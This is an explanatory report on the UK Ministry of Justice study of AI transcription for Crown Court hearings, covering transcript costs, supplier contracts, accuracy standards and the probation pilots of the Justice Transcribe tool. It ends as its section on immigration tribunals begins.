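# The UK Ministry of Justice study of AI court transcripts

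## How Crown Court transcripts are made, paid for and checked

On 14 April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced, in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a study of AI transcription of court hearings. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the ministry's agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, leads the research. The study will explore whether Justice Transcribe, the ministry's in-house AI tool for turning speech into text, could transcribe hearings faster and more cheaply than the present method while meeting the accuracy that HMCTS requires of official transcripts. Victims now pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a record of their own cases.

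A transcript is the official word-for-word record of a hearing, made from the court's audio recording. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases, records every hearing, while magistrates' courts record none, according to the government's service page, *Apply for a transcript of a court or tribunal hearing*. A Crown Court trial is transcribed only if someone orders a transcript, and that person usually pays for it.

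### From the recording to the reader

HMCTS keeps Crown Court audio on a central system called DARTS (Digital Audio Recording, Transcription and Storage). A contracted supplier, a private company that HMCTS has appointed to produce transcripts for particular courts, logs in and downloads the file. In the civil and family courts, staff have to find the recording and send it, which takes ten working days on average according to HMCTS's *Guidance for requesting a transcript* (2025). This wait does not apply to Crown Court hearings held in open court.

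To order a transcript, an applicant fills in form EX107, HMCTS's *Request for transcription of Court or Tribunal proceedings* (2025). The applicant names the court, case and judge, gives the date and approximate start and end times, and chooses a delivery speed. They can order the whole hearing or just a part, such as the prosecution's opening, one witness's evidence or the judge's summing-up to the jury. Sentencing remarks, the part that matters most in the dispute over cost, are what the judge says in court when passing sentence, including the reasons. By signing the form, the applicant agrees to pay for whatever the supplier produces.

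Victims of rape and other sexual offences, and relatives of homicide victims, can apply for the sentencing remarks free of charge. The court answers within 20 working days. Defendants cannot use this route, and anyone who wants more than the remarks must use EX107 and pay the supplier's listed price.

The form goes to the court where the hearing took place, which has two working days to process it. The court decides whether the person may order the transcript and whether a judge must read the finished text before the supplier releases it. It is unclear how often a judge is involved in the first decision. The Ministry of Justice's *Framework Agreement for the Provision of Court Reporting and Transcription Services* (2023) lists the Crown Court as a jurisdiction where requests need judicial permission. *Crown Courts*, the price and ordering page of eScribers, which supplies much of south-east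 England, says only that the company may have to seek permission, depending on the nature of the case and the customer's connection with it. Orders from the registrar who prepares criminal appeals need neither permission nor approval.

A person then listens and types. The supplier can ask the court for the case papers, which helps with names and technical terms. The text must be verbatim, except that in a judge's ruling or judgment the typist leaves out false starts, where the judge begins a sentence, breaks off and begins again. The supplier certifies the finished transcript as "an accurate and complete record of the proceedings or part thereof".

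Under the framework agreement, the supplier must redact transcripts before release, which means removing names or details covered by a reporting restriction. A reporting restriction is a law or court order that forbids publishing certain details of a case. For example, the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 gives complainants in sexual cases anonymity for life, and judges can make orders to protect young or vulnerable witnesses. The supplier's staff check the type of case (some carry restrictions automatically), the order form or the DARTS entry, and the audio, in case the judge mentions an order that nobody wrote down. If they are unsure, they must ask the court. Each supplier must also report the cases where it applied a restriction wrongly and the cases where nobody told it that one existed.

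Redaction also depends on who will read the transcript. The registrar of criminal appeals normally receives the full text. So does the Attorney General's Office when it considers whether a sentence was too lenient, along with a warning about the restrictions. One hearing can therefore need more than one version of its transcript. Speech recognition software, which turns recorded or live speech into text, could replace the typing, but all of this work would remain.

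If the court has asked for a judge's approval, the supplier sends the court a draft, then makes the judge's corrections and resends it until the judge is satisfied. The supplier must deliver the approved text to the customer within one working day of its return. The time the judge takes does not count towards the supplier's deadline. Faster typing would not shorten the approval stage, which alone could add weeks, if not months, according to Robbie Moore, the Conservative MP who opened the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Court and Tribunal Transcripts Debate* (2026).

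The supplier estimates the price from the length of the hearing, and a private customer normally pays the full estimate before work begins. When the transcript is finished, the supplier calculates the actual price from the word count, then either refunds any overpayment or collects the balance before releasing the text. Crown Court customers can choose delivery overnight, in 48 hours, or in 3, 7 or 12 working days. A supplier that misses the chosen deadline may charge only the rate for the speed it achieved.

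### One supplier for each area

HMCTS currently orders transcription under a framework agreement, a contract that fixes terms in advance with a group of approved companies. The agreement runs from 8 June 2023 to 30 June 2027. The Ministry of Justice's award record (2023) lists eight companies and a total value of £22,093,699, which also covers civil work and stenographers who attend hearings in person. The Ministry of Justice's *Framework for Court Reporting & Transcription (CRT) Services* (2022), the notice that invited bids, set the first contracts at two years with an option of up to two more. It weighted bids 63% on technical merit, 27% on price and 10% on social value.

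Price counted for about a quarter of the contract decision, and the companies competed on it before any victim placed an order. HMCTS now divides the Crown Court among five of them. Acolad covers London and Leeds, Epiq covers most of the Midlands, Marten Walsh Cherer covers the north-west and some of Yorkshire, The Transcription Agency covers Wales and the south-west, and eScribers covers the south-east. Each also covers a few courts elsewhere. Customers must use the company assigned to the court that heard the case.

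HMCTS pays for the transcripts it needs. Members of the public pay the supplier directly, at rates that Moore and Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to HMCTS on open data, both describe as commercial. Byrom argued in the Law Gazette in 2026 that the high cost to the public is "neither inevitable nor accidental" but follows from how HMCTS chose to buy the service. Moore called the geographical split a monopoly that drives up prices.

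The civil courts offer a partial test of that charge, because there the customer can choose any of the five companies. Suppliers price by the folio, a block of 72 words, and HMCTS publishes the most that each may charge for the two standard speeds. These were the maximum rates in its guidance of October 2025:

| Supplier | 12 working days, per folio | 48 hours, per folio | Copy of an existing transcript |
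|---|---|---|---|
| Acolad | £0.83 | £1.47 | £0.00 |
| eScribers | £1.09 | £1.41 | £0.10 per page |
| Epiq | £1.12 | £1.40 | £0.35 per folio |
| Marten Walsh Cherer | £1.28 | £1.53 | £0.35 per page |
| The Transcription Agency | £1.50 | £1.99 | £0.45 per page |

At the slower speed, the most expensive company's maximum rate is almost double the cheapest company's. Civil litigants can save up to 45% by shopping around, an option not open to victims whose cases went through the Crown Court. Some civil rates have since risen slightly, and eScribers' *Civil & Family Courts and Tribunals* lists £1.12 and £1.45.

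The same guidance has no price table for the Crown Court. The applicant sends in the form and the supplier replies with a price. The framework agreement caps the price per folio at every speed, including the overnight service offered only in criminal cases, and lets the caps rise with inflation by up to 5% in June 2025 and again in June 2026. The ministry blacked out the caps before publishing the agreement. The agreement also requires suppliers to publish their rates on their websites. Acolad's *Court Transcripts* gives a starting rate for civil work but offers Crown Court customers a quotation, while eScribers lists all its Crown Court rates, from £1.09 per folio for 12 working days to £1.51 overnight, before VAT.

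Those eScribers figures complicate the monopoly argument. At the two speeds that can be compared, its Crown Court rates match its civil maximums in the October 2025 table. So in its area at least, Crown Court customers, who cannot choose their supplier, pay no more than the maximum for civil customers, who can. It is impossible to judge whether the same is true of the other four without their prices.

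### What a trial costs

An hour-long hearing in which people speak at 150 words a minute produces 9,000 words, or 125 folios of 72 words each. At eScribers' cheapest Crown Court rate, the transcript costs £136.25, or £163.50 with 20% VAT. The larger figures below rest on a guess that a court records five hours of speech a day, five days a week.

| Length | Words | Folios | Cost at £1.09 | With VAT |
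|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 9,000 | 125 | £136 | £164 |
| One day | 45,000 | 625 | £681 | £818 |
| Seven weeks | 1,575,000 | 21,875 | £23,844 | £28,613 |

Moore told MPs about a woman from Berkshire, the complainant in a rape trial that lasted seven weeks and ended in an acquittal. The BBC had reported that a transcript of the whole trial would cost her more than £30,000. The table's estimate for the slowest service is within a few per cent of that. It assumes 125 folios an hour, but eScribers tells customers to expect two and a half a minute, or 150 an hour, which would bring the total to £34,335 with VAT. Acolad's estimate for civil hearings, £102 an hour at 85p a folio, implies 120 folios an hour, or about £27,500 for the trial at eScribers' rate. A real trial also loses time to late starts, legal argument and jury deliberation, so these totals are only a rough check.

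An ordinary price per word, multiplied by a million and a half words, is enough to explain this woman's £30,000 quote without any overcharging. Halving the rate would still leave her with a bill of around £15,000. A supplier would have to charge less than 5p a folio to bring the price of the seven-week transcript down to £1,000 before VAT. Software can produce a first draft very cheaply, but a person who checks it by listening to the recording once, at normal speed, needs 175 hours for this trial. The saving from AI therefore depends heavily on how much of the recording a person still has to listen to.

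Sentencing remarks cost much less to transcribe. Half an hour of a judge speaking at the same pace costs about £68 before VAT, which helps explain why free access began with sentencing remarks.

Once a transcript exists, later customers pay only the copy rate. Assuming 360 words to a typed page, which is reasonable for the layout the contract prescribes, the seven-week trial fills 4,375 pages, and a copy at eScribers' 10p a page costs about £440 before VAT. The first customer therefore pays nearly the whole cost. However, if a second authorised request arrives before the supplier has finished, the customers split the total equally. A victim gets no benefit from either arrangement if nobody else has ordered the transcript or is about to.

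### The accuracy standard

Sarah Sackman, the minister for courts, said in a written parliamentary answer that the contract requires suppliers to produce Crown Court transcripts to 99.5% accuracy, and that the ministry was aiming for a similar level from AI (Sackman, 2025, *Law Reporting*).

Sackman did not define the percentage. Researchers who test speech recognition mostly use a measure called word error rate. They compare the transcript with a reference text, which a careful listener has prepared from the same audio, and count the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the added words (insertions). Then:

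word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a witness says "I did not see him leave the house" and the transcript reads "I did see him leave that house then". The typist or machine has dropped "not", changed "the" to "that" and added "then". Three errors in the witness's eight words give an error rate of 37.5%.

If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, then 99.5% accuracy allows 45 errors in the hour of 9,000 words, or one every 80 seconds, and nearly 7,900 over the seven-week trial. This is a demanding standard for typing, but a transcript that meets it can still contain errors that matter, because the formula gives every word the same weight. The lost "not" reverses the witness's evidence but counts the same as the stray "then".

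The usual calculation also ignores punctuation and who was speaking, so a court transcript that attributed the barrister's question to the witness could still score perfectly. False starts cause a similar but smaller problem. Under the contract, typists must leave them out of a judge's ruling. A machine that kept them would therefore be marked down for insertions if the reference text followed the contract, but not if it followed the audio.

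It is hard to tell from the contract how HMCTS deals with any of this. The Ministry of Justice's framework agreement has a section on quality and an annex on transcript requirements, but neither contains the 99.5% figure or a method for counting errors. Suppliers must check their own work by dip sampling, which means inspecting a selection of transcripts, but the agreement leaves the sample size to later discussion. Each supplier reports to the ministry on transcripts that fail the quality criteria. If a customer and a supplier disagree about a transcript's accuracy, the ministry's decision is final. The detailed performance measures belong in an annex to a further set of terms, but the published copy of those terms is blank except for a heading. The full terms may well include a definition of accuracy, but the public cannot see them and so cannot tell what standard a human transcript must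 meet, or whether an AI transcript would have to meet the same one.

*Annex A to Order Form*, part of a separate public-sector transcription contract, is more explicit about how accuracy is checked. It sets a lower minimum of 98%, but it requires a random check of at least 1% of the work each month. Checkers must sort errors into critical and non-critical, so a missing "not" can be counted differently from a stray "then".

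## 2019 to 2025: complaints about cost and the first official answers on AI

People trying to overturn convictions complained about the price of transcripts before victims' groups did. According to The Justice Gap's *Open Justice*, a prisoner claimed in 2017 to have paid £11,000 for the transcripts of his trial. A client of APPEAL, a charity that investigates possible wrongful convictions, was quoted £19,000 for a three-week trial. One transcription company said it charged an average of £150 plus VAT per court hour and that an hour of speech takes about five hours to type. That is about £30 per hour of typing, which must also cover the company's other costs.

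*Digital Justice* (2019), by HMCTS adviser Natalie Byrom, examined what data the courts should collect and share. It came out of three months she spent at HMCTS at the invitation of its chief executive, Susan Acland-Hood, according to The Legal Education Foundation. Byrom later wrote that she had used the report to raise concerns about the cost of transcripts on behalf of the people she consulted. Since then, campaigners have also asked for a public repository of transcripts that someone has already paid for, so that others can read them without paying again.

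### Three groups with different needs

In *Open justice* (November 2022), the House of Commons Justice Committee, which scrutinises the ministry, recommended that HMCTS explore a pilot of AI transcription to see whether it could cut costs, and that it review its contracts with suppliers. APPEAL and JUST: Access had both suggested speech recognition in their evidence. APPEAL pointed to its use in Australia, while JUST: Access, a social enterprise, had its own AI transcription tool to promote.

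Journalists told the committee that they needed transcripts to report cases accurately. Lizzie Dearden, then home affairs correspondent of the Independent, said courts told her that she could get a judge's unpublished sentencing remarks only by obtaining the transcript. Byrom said a transcript of a whole trial could cost up to £20,000, and called this one of the "big barriers" to reporting.

People who say they were wrongly convicted usually need much more than the remarks, because the error they are looking for could be anywhere in the evidence. APPEAL described a client whose trial lasted over 60 hours and whose transcript would cost more than £10,000. A senior Court of Appeal judge had said that missing records can make it "markedly difficult" to decide whether an old conviction is safe. According to The Justice Gap, courts destroy transcripts after five years, so a prisoner who takes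 too long to raise the money may no longer be able to buy one.

Victims often want a transcript because they missed most of the trial. Some stay away to avoid reliving the crime or sitting beside the defendant's family. Others told campaigners that police or court staff had advised them not to watch after giving evidence. Even those who attend may remember little of it. The judge's summing-up or sentencing remarks would be enough for many victims, but an appeal lawyer may need every word of a witness's answer.

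The Lord Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals also told the committee that transcripts, when first produced, commonly contain significant errors and omissions. They were explaining why publishing more transcripts would take up resources, and the committee's report gives no error rate. But if typists' first drafts often need correction, the fair comparison is between unchecked AI drafts and unchecked human drafts.

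### The quotes that made the issue public

Individual cases drew far more attention than the committee had. BBC News reported five of the six quotes below, in *Court transcript costs are exploitative* (October 2023), *'Shock' as victim's family quoted £22k for rape trial transcript* (2024) and *'I want to know what went on in my rape trial'* (2025). David Davis, a Conservative MP, gave the sixth to the Commons in September 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Point of order* (2024). Julie, Violet and Caroline are pseudonyms.

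| Who asked | What for | Quote |
|---|---|---|
| Juliana Terlizzi | Ten-day rape trial, conviction | £7,459 |
| Claire | Sentencing remarks, attempted murder | Almost £300 |
| Julie, a complainant's mother | Rape trial, acquittal | £22,000 |
| Violet | Five-week rape trial, acquittal | More than £30,000 |
| Caroline | Rape trial, acquittal | £7,000 |
| David Davis MP | Trial of Lucy Letby | £100,000, later £9,000 |

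Terlizzi's former partner drugged and raped her in 2020. After his conviction her therapist advised her to read the transcript, since she could barely remember what people had said in court. The court refused her a free copy because her case was not exceptional enough, and sent her to the supplier, Acolad.

BBC News' *Empower victims with court transcripts* gives her exact quote as £7,459.20. Without 20% VAT that is £6,216, which pays for exactly 7,770 folios at Acolad's listed rate of 80p per 72-word folio. At 120 folios an hour, the pace implied by Acolad's later civil estimates, this is nearly 65 hours of speech, or six and a half hours for each day of the trial, which is a lot for a court day. Acolad said it had based the estimate on the length of the audio, so it may have counted stretches in which nobody spoke.

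The basis for Violet's quote is less clear. She appears to be the Berkshire woman whose trial, according to Robbie Moore, lasted seven weeks. At that length, eScribers' lowest rate would explain the quote. The BBC reported a five-week trial, for which the same rate gives only about £20,400 with VAT. The highest rate the BBC found among the contracted companies, £1.71 a folio, would give about £32,000. If the trial lasted five weeks, her supplier either charged a rate near the top of the range or estimated a high number of folios.

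Davis wanted the transcript of the trial of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering seven infants. He has since argued that her conviction is unsafe. He did not say why Manchester Crown Court's figure fell by 91%. One possible reason is that much of the transcript already existed and the court had switched to the copy rate. The Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, called the first figure "outrageous" and promised to look into the matter.

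The Ministry of Justice told the BBC in 2023 that victims very rarely asked for a transcript of a whole trial, and that sentencing remarks, the more usual request, typically cost about £40. In June 2025 Sackman put the typical price at £45 to £50, but said in the same answer that the ministry held no central record of average quotes. In January 2026 she said it also had no data on what victims had paid for sentencing remarks or how many had withdrawn their requests. Because a quote for a whole trial can reach five figures, the rarity of requests is also poor evidence of how many victims want one.

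Claire, whose former partner had tried to kill her, eventually got the remarks in her case free of charge because someone else had already paid to have them transcribed.

The Open Justice For All campaign grew out of such experiences. In the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *A survivor’s drive to campaign for accessible court transcripts* (2024), one of its founders, a survivor of domestic and sexual abuse, describes how it began with a petition and became a joint effort with Claire Waxman, then Victims' Commissioner for London. The campaign mainly called for free transcripts for victims. It also called for victims to be able to watch the rest of a trial by live link, and for magistrates' courts to start recording their hearings. Cheaper transcription will not help victims in magistrates' courts until those hearings are recorded.

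In October 2023, Sarah Olney, Terlizzi's MP, tabled a motion in Parliament urging the ministry to explore AI and captioning software as ways to reduce costs (UK Parliament, 2023). She also tabled an amendment to the Victims and Prisoners Bill that would have let victims request transcripts free of charge. Forty people, including MPs from six parties, signed her open letter in support.

### What ministers said about AI

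By then the ministry had already decided against automation. On 20 December 2022, seven weeks after the committee's report, Mike Freer, the Conservative courts minister, said officials had considered full automation while preparing to replace the transcription contracts. He accepted that it might save time and money, but said transcripts had to be 99.5% accurate and even "software with learning capability" could not yet reliably achieve that "without human intervention". The current framework agreement began six months later.

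Freer objected to software working alone. His answer did not rule out having a typist correct a machine's draft. Acolad told the BBC in 2023 that the sensitivity of court work "limited" its use of AI-assisted tools, which suggests that it used them to some extent.

Olney asked in November 2023 what had happened to the committee's recommendation. Freer replied that the most recent pilots of voice-to-text technology had not been accurate enough (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He did not name the software or give an error rate. Later that month the Ministry of Justice said it would explore how technology could reduce the cost of transcription, "with a view to passing on the savings to parties".

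In January 2024 another MP asked about AI transcripts, and Freer gave almost the same answer as in December 2022, repeating several phrases. The pilots may have confirmed the earlier assessment, or officials may have reused the text. Without the pilot results, it is impossible to tell whether the ministry had tested anything new in those 13 months.

After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the new government's first answer set a higher standard for accuracy. That September, Heidi Alexander, the new courts minister, wrote, "Transcripts must be 100% accurate," and added that anyone who had used voice dictation knew it made mistakes. Taken literally, this standard would also rule out human typists, whose contract requires only 99.5%. She probably meant only that accuracy matters, since her colleagues never repeated the figure in their later answers.

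Davis raised the Letby quote again on 22 April 2025. The Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told him that the previous government's speech-to-text pilot had not been accurate enough and that the ministry was now looking at AI models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), she hoped to find one accurate, fast and cheap enough for transcripts to be published. On 2 May Sackman, who had succeeded Alexander, answered a written question about the level of accuracy Mahmood required. Sackman cited the contract's 99.5% and said the ministry was "targeting a similar level" for AI. Later that month Mahmood told MPs that technology that was accurate enough was not very far away, "but we are not quite there yet".

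Between 2022 and 2025, ministers went from explaining why software could not do the job to looking for software that could. The accuracy they required barely changed, apart from Alexander's figure of 100%. In these answers, ministers gave no test results and did not say whether a person would check the AI's text before a victim received it. Sackman's word "similar" also left room for lower accuracy, and even 99% would mean twice as many errors as the contract allows.

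### Free sentencing remarks

While the search for software went on, the government began paying for some transcripts. On 28 May 2024 it opened a 12-month pilot in which victims of rape and other serious sexual offences could apply for free transcripts of the sentencing remarks in their cases, as bereaved families in homicide cases already could. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *Rape and serious sexual offences free sentencing remarks pilot*, the ministry chose the remarks because they summarise the case against the defendant and can help a victim understand the outcome. The pilot covered sentencing hearings from as far back as March 2012. A judge still had to agree to release the text and could withhold part or all of it.

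HMCTS had received 498 applications by 25 April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences* (2025), about 45 a month. Charlotte, a campaigner who publicised the pilot, told the BBC that the number could have been much higher if promotion had not started several months late. One applicant, Sarah, heard of the scheme only through Charlotte's campaign. She had expected to leave the envelope unopened in a drawer, but found the judge's ten pages "so empowering, so validating".

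On 22 May 2025 Mahmood announced that the scheme would continue after the pilot, as the Independent Sentencing Review had recommended. Alexander had promised an evaluation of its cost, uptake and effect on victims, but ministers gave no cost in their answers announcing the continuation. At Sackman's typical price of £45 to £50, transcribing the remarks for all 498 applicants would cost roughly £22,000 to £25,000, less than the quote for Violet's trial. This estimate excludes the time of judges and court staff and assumes that every application succeeded.

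Scotland's experience suggests that such extra costs can be large. Its pilot of free transcripts for complainants in High Court sexual offence cases started in March 2024 with a budget of £100,000. According to the Scottish Government's *Free transcripts for complainers in High Court sexual offence cases*, ministers added £50,000 because of high initial demand and the cost of redaction. By February 2025 the pilot had received 87 applications, so the £150,000 total allowed about £1,700 for each.

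Olney had also suggested giving victims the audio, which would avoid transcription. Freer pointed out that victims could already ask a judge for permission to listen at a court building. In July 2025 Sackman said HMCTS did not have the technical capability to share audio files. Since suppliers routinely download Crown Court recordings, the difficulty is presumably giving the public secure access. Sackman added that expanding free transcripts would put demands on courts already under considerable pressure.

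The pilot did not help Violet, Caroline or Julie's daughter, because a judge makes sentencing remarks only after a conviction. Waxman asked the government to give complainants the judge's summing-up for free when a trial ends in acquittal. By January 2026 the government was using the Sentencing Act to extend free sentencing remarks to victims of every kind of crime, but still only where the Crown Court had passed a sentence.

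## 2025 to 2026: the Justice Transcribe tool in probation and the tribunals

The Ministry of Justice was testing transcription software on less exacting work while its ministers were telling MPs that such software was not yet accurate enough for Crown Court transcripts. In late 2024 the ministry created the Justice AI Unit, a team of engineers, designers and policy staff. By June 2025 the unit was piloting transcription tools with probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community, as its director, Dan James, wrote in *Welcome to the Justice AI Unit blog* (2025). By then, HMCTS had finished a separate test in the immigration tribunals.

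By mid-September 2026 probation officers had used Justice Transcribe to summarise 1.5 million meetings. Nearly all the published evidence on the tool concerns how often staff use it, how much they like it and how much time it might save them. Very little concerns transcription accuracy, which the Crown Court study has to establish.

### From speech to summary

Tools of this kind turn a conversation into a written record in four steps. The first is to record the audio on a phone, a laptop or a microphone in the room. Every later step depends on how clear the recording is, so people who sit far from the microphone or talk over each other cause problems throughout. If each speaker has a separate microphone, the software can keep the voices apart from the start.

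The next step is speech recognition. The software cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much sound each slice contains at each pitch. A neural network trained on many thousands of hours of speech paired with text then predicts the most likely words. It uses the surrounding words as well as the sound, so it can choose "court" over "caught" even when a speaker pronounces them identically. Where the audio is unclear, it can produce a fluent phrase that fits the context but that nobody said, an error often called hallucination. Many systems also leave out "um" and repeated words because the texts they were trained on omitted them. These omissions are convenient in meeting notes but are errors in a verbatim record of a witness's evidence.

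The software must also work out who is speaking, a step called diarisation. It splits the audio where the voice seems to change, computes a numerical profile of each stretch and groups the stretches with similar profiles. A person or another program must then attach names to the resulting labels, such as "Speaker 1". Short answers give the software little audio to analyse, though a single "yes" can matter a great deal in court. A probation meeting usually has two speakers, whereas a Crown Court trial has a judge, at least two barristers, a clerk and a series of witnesses.

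Finally, a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, writes the summary from the transcript, following instructions or a template of headings. It selects, reorders and rephrases the material, which can hide earlier errors. Suppose a man on probation says "I haven't been drinking since Friday" and the speech recognition produces "I have been drinking since Friday". The summary may then read "He reported drinking since Friday", which gives the reader no reason to suspect a mistake. The model can also introduce new errors, for instance by attributing the officer's suggestion to the offender.

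A court transcript needs only the first three steps. A good summary can come from a transcript full of small mistakes, so praise for Justice Transcribe's summaries is weak evidence that its transcripts are accurate.

### Which models the tool uses

The ministry has not named the speech recognition system or the language model in Justice Transcribe, or published its code. Government departments are supposed to describe such tools in a public register, using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress report with figures up to 14 September 2026, still listed the entry for Justice Transcribe as pending eleven months after the tool came into use.

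Justice Transcribe may work similarly to *Minute*, another government tool, which transcribes and summarises meetings. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds software for the public sector, has published Minute's code. Minute converts the audio file to a suitable format, then sends it to one of several commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Speech-to-Text and Amazon's AWS Transcribe, depending on the length and quality of the recording. A language model then turns the text into minutes using a template for, say, a planning committee or a care assessment. Minute also separates the speakers and lets users request edits through a chat window, according to Slator's *UK Confirms Trial of AI Transcription in Courts and Doctors Surgeries*.

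The ministry does not mention Minute in its descriptions of Justice Transcribe, and the two may have nothing in common. But Minute shows that an "in-house" government tool can rely on a private company's speech recognition. If Justice Transcribe does too, its accuracy could change whenever that company updates its system, and HMCTS would have to repeat its tests. Without the missing record, outsiders also cannot look up how the same system has performed elsewhere.

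### The probation pilots

Probation was a natural place to start because officers spend much of their time writing up meetings. The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) gave transcription for probation officers as an example of how AI could reduce administrative work under its "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach.

The pilots took place in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. The Justice AI Unit's *Speech AI* reports early results of a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5 for usability and effectiveness. One officer described finishing all the notes from ten appointments before going home at 8pm, which had "never happened before". Previously, the officer would have spent the next morning catching up.

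The unit does not give the number of officers, the length of the pilots or how it measured note-taking time. An archived government page, *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, attributes the 75% to "early pilot testing". A lower figure appeared after the tool had spread. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, cites a reported reduction of 50% and refers to the period from October 2025 to June 2026. A 50% reduction leaves an officer with twice as much note-taking as a 75% reduction. The difference may come from how the ministry measured the time, or from the early volunteers being unusually keen.

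In October 2025 David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor, said the ministry would give Justice Transcribe to 1,000 probation officers (So, 2025, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*). The ministry extended it to all probation officers in February and March 2026, over 12,000 people according to the explorer.

The usage figures reflect that expansion. The first three totals below come from the first edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published on 24 February, and from the June and August editions. The fourth comes from the explorer. The weekly averages are approximate because they are calculated from totals that the ministry rounds.

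| Count from 7 October 2025 to | Meetings summarised | Average per week since the previous count | Hours saved if each meeting saves ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 41,000 | 133,000 |
| 29 July 2026 | 1,200,000 | 49,000 | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1,500,000 | 45,000 | 250,000 |

Weekly use rose about fivefold when the rest of the service received the tool, then levelled off over the summer. The number of officers with the tool rose faster, so average use fell. If roughly 1,000 people had it in the first four months, each used it about eight times a week. Since June, with 12,000 users, the average has been about four. Some of the 12,000 probably hold few supervision meetings, and the summer holidays will have reduced the figure, but results from the first users still may not hold for the average officer. The releases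 don't give the total number of probation meetings, so nobody outside the ministry can tell what share the tool covers.

Staff who rate the tool remain very positive. By 2 June they had submitted more than 63,000 reviews in the app, about one for every 13 meetings, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. The Ministry of Justice warns that the reviews are voluntary and do not represent all users. The ratings also measure satisfaction, so they do not reflect errors that staff did not notice.

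### Ten minutes a meeting

The Ministry of Justice estimated that Justice Transcribe saves 25,000 hours across the probation service by multiplying the number of meetings by ten minutes. It has not published a measurement of the hours saved. A team in HM Prison and Probation Service provided the ten-minute figure as "a broad operational assumption". In its February release, the ministry called the total "an illustrative estimate only", which did not account for differences in the length or type of meeting, how staff used the tool or the quality of the summary.

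In a quotation on the unit's page *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, Lammy describes the trials as "saving 25,000 hours of time" by helping to transcribe more than 150,000 meetings. He gives the same number without the qualification, and so presents an assumption as a result.

The most widely repeated figure, 450,000 hours a year, is a forecast. It first appeared in the June release, where the Ministry of Justice described it as a modelled estimate based on assumptions about how many staff adopt the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time it saves per meeting. The ministry did not publish the model. The August edition announces a forecast in its introduction but does not contain one. It also gives the 200,000 hours figure twice, once for meetings summarised and once for meetings transcribed. Adding the two would probably count the same meetings twice.

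If the forecast is based on saving ten minutes a meeting, a saving of 450,000 hours requires 2.7 million meetings a year. From June to mid-September, officers were summarising meetings at a rate of nearly 2.5 million a year, so that part of the forecast looks realistic. Almost all the uncertainty is in the ten-minute figure. At five minutes a meeting, the saving would be 225,000 hours. The full forecast is equivalent to about 43 minutes a week for each of 12,000 officers.

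The pilot results do not establish what percentage of note-writing time the tool saves, because the ministry has not published how long the notes took before. Saving ten minutes on the notes of a meeting is a 75% reduction if they used to take an officer about 13 minutes, and a 50% reduction if they took 20 minutes. Both starting times are plausible.

On 9 June 2026 the forecast reappeared in the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* as "18,750 calendar days", which is 450,000 hours divided by 24. In working days of seven and a half hours, it would be 60,000. Using calendar days makes the forecast look smaller, so the choice of unit was probably not an attempt to exaggerate.

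Checking AI output may also take up the time saved in writing. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that AI can increase a user's administrative work when the output needs careful review, or move the work to someone else. They give the example of Hertfordshire Constabulary, which tried using language models to write witness statements. Police officers had less to do, but the disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service had more, because they had to disclose every version of each statement. The courts could face similar extra work if an AI draft, a corrected draft and a final transcript all have to be kept and someone later disputes the differences.

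The same paper questions whether automatic notes improve the relationship between officer and offender, since taking notes by hand may be a way of engaging with someone. The officers quoted by the Justice AI Unit disagree. One said, "I actually have time to actually look at the person in front of me". The unit chose which officers to quote, but the complaint that writing gets in the way of listening is credible, and it may be a better argument for the tool than the hours it saves.

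### The National Audit Office case study

On 14 October 2026 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending on behalf of Parliament, published a case study of the tool. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* is the first in a series meant to give civil servants practical examples. It covers how the ministry and the prison and probation service made their decisions, governed the project, tested the tool, introduced it and evaluated it. From this it derives five steps for other public bodies:

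1. Identify opportunities for improvement.
2. Develop solutions that meet operational needs.
3. Implement the change at scale.
4. Realise the benefits and sustain them.
5. Make the change part of normal operations.

The ministry tested and piloted the tool during 2025 before giving it to every probation officer, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* (2026). Staff reported spending less time on notes, producing better records and engaging more effectively with the people they supervised. The lessons for other organisations were to involve frontline staff, test a tool before deploying it widely and use feedback to sustain the benefits. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said the study could help organisations "realise productivity benefits by saving staff time".

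The case study also gives the figure of 450,000 hours a year. This matches the ministry's forecast from June, so it is presumably the same estimate and not a measurement, even though it appears in an auditor's publication.

The lessons fit the way the Justice AI Unit had said it would work. James described placing technologists in frontline roles, including in probation, and seating product, engineering, policy, risk and security staff together so that they could solve problems from the first day. The unit preferred small teams, sometimes of only two people, and continuous improvement rather than long planning phases. Continuous improvement suits a tool whose users can report a fault and soon see whether a new version fixes it. The approach involves risk staff from the beginning, but it does not provide an independent check on accuracy, which matters more in a court.

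The advice about feedback is also harder to apply to court transcripts. A probation officer uses Justice Transcribe several times a week and soon learns what it gets wrong, but a victim may only ever read one transcript. If it contains a plausible error about a part of the trial the victim missed, HMCTS will never receive a complaint to learn from.

### Accuracy in the tribunals

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber is a tribunal that hears appeals against Home Office decisions, such as refusals of asylum. Its hearings are more comparable to those in the Crown Court because several people speak, some through interpreters, and the judge must decide the case on what they say.

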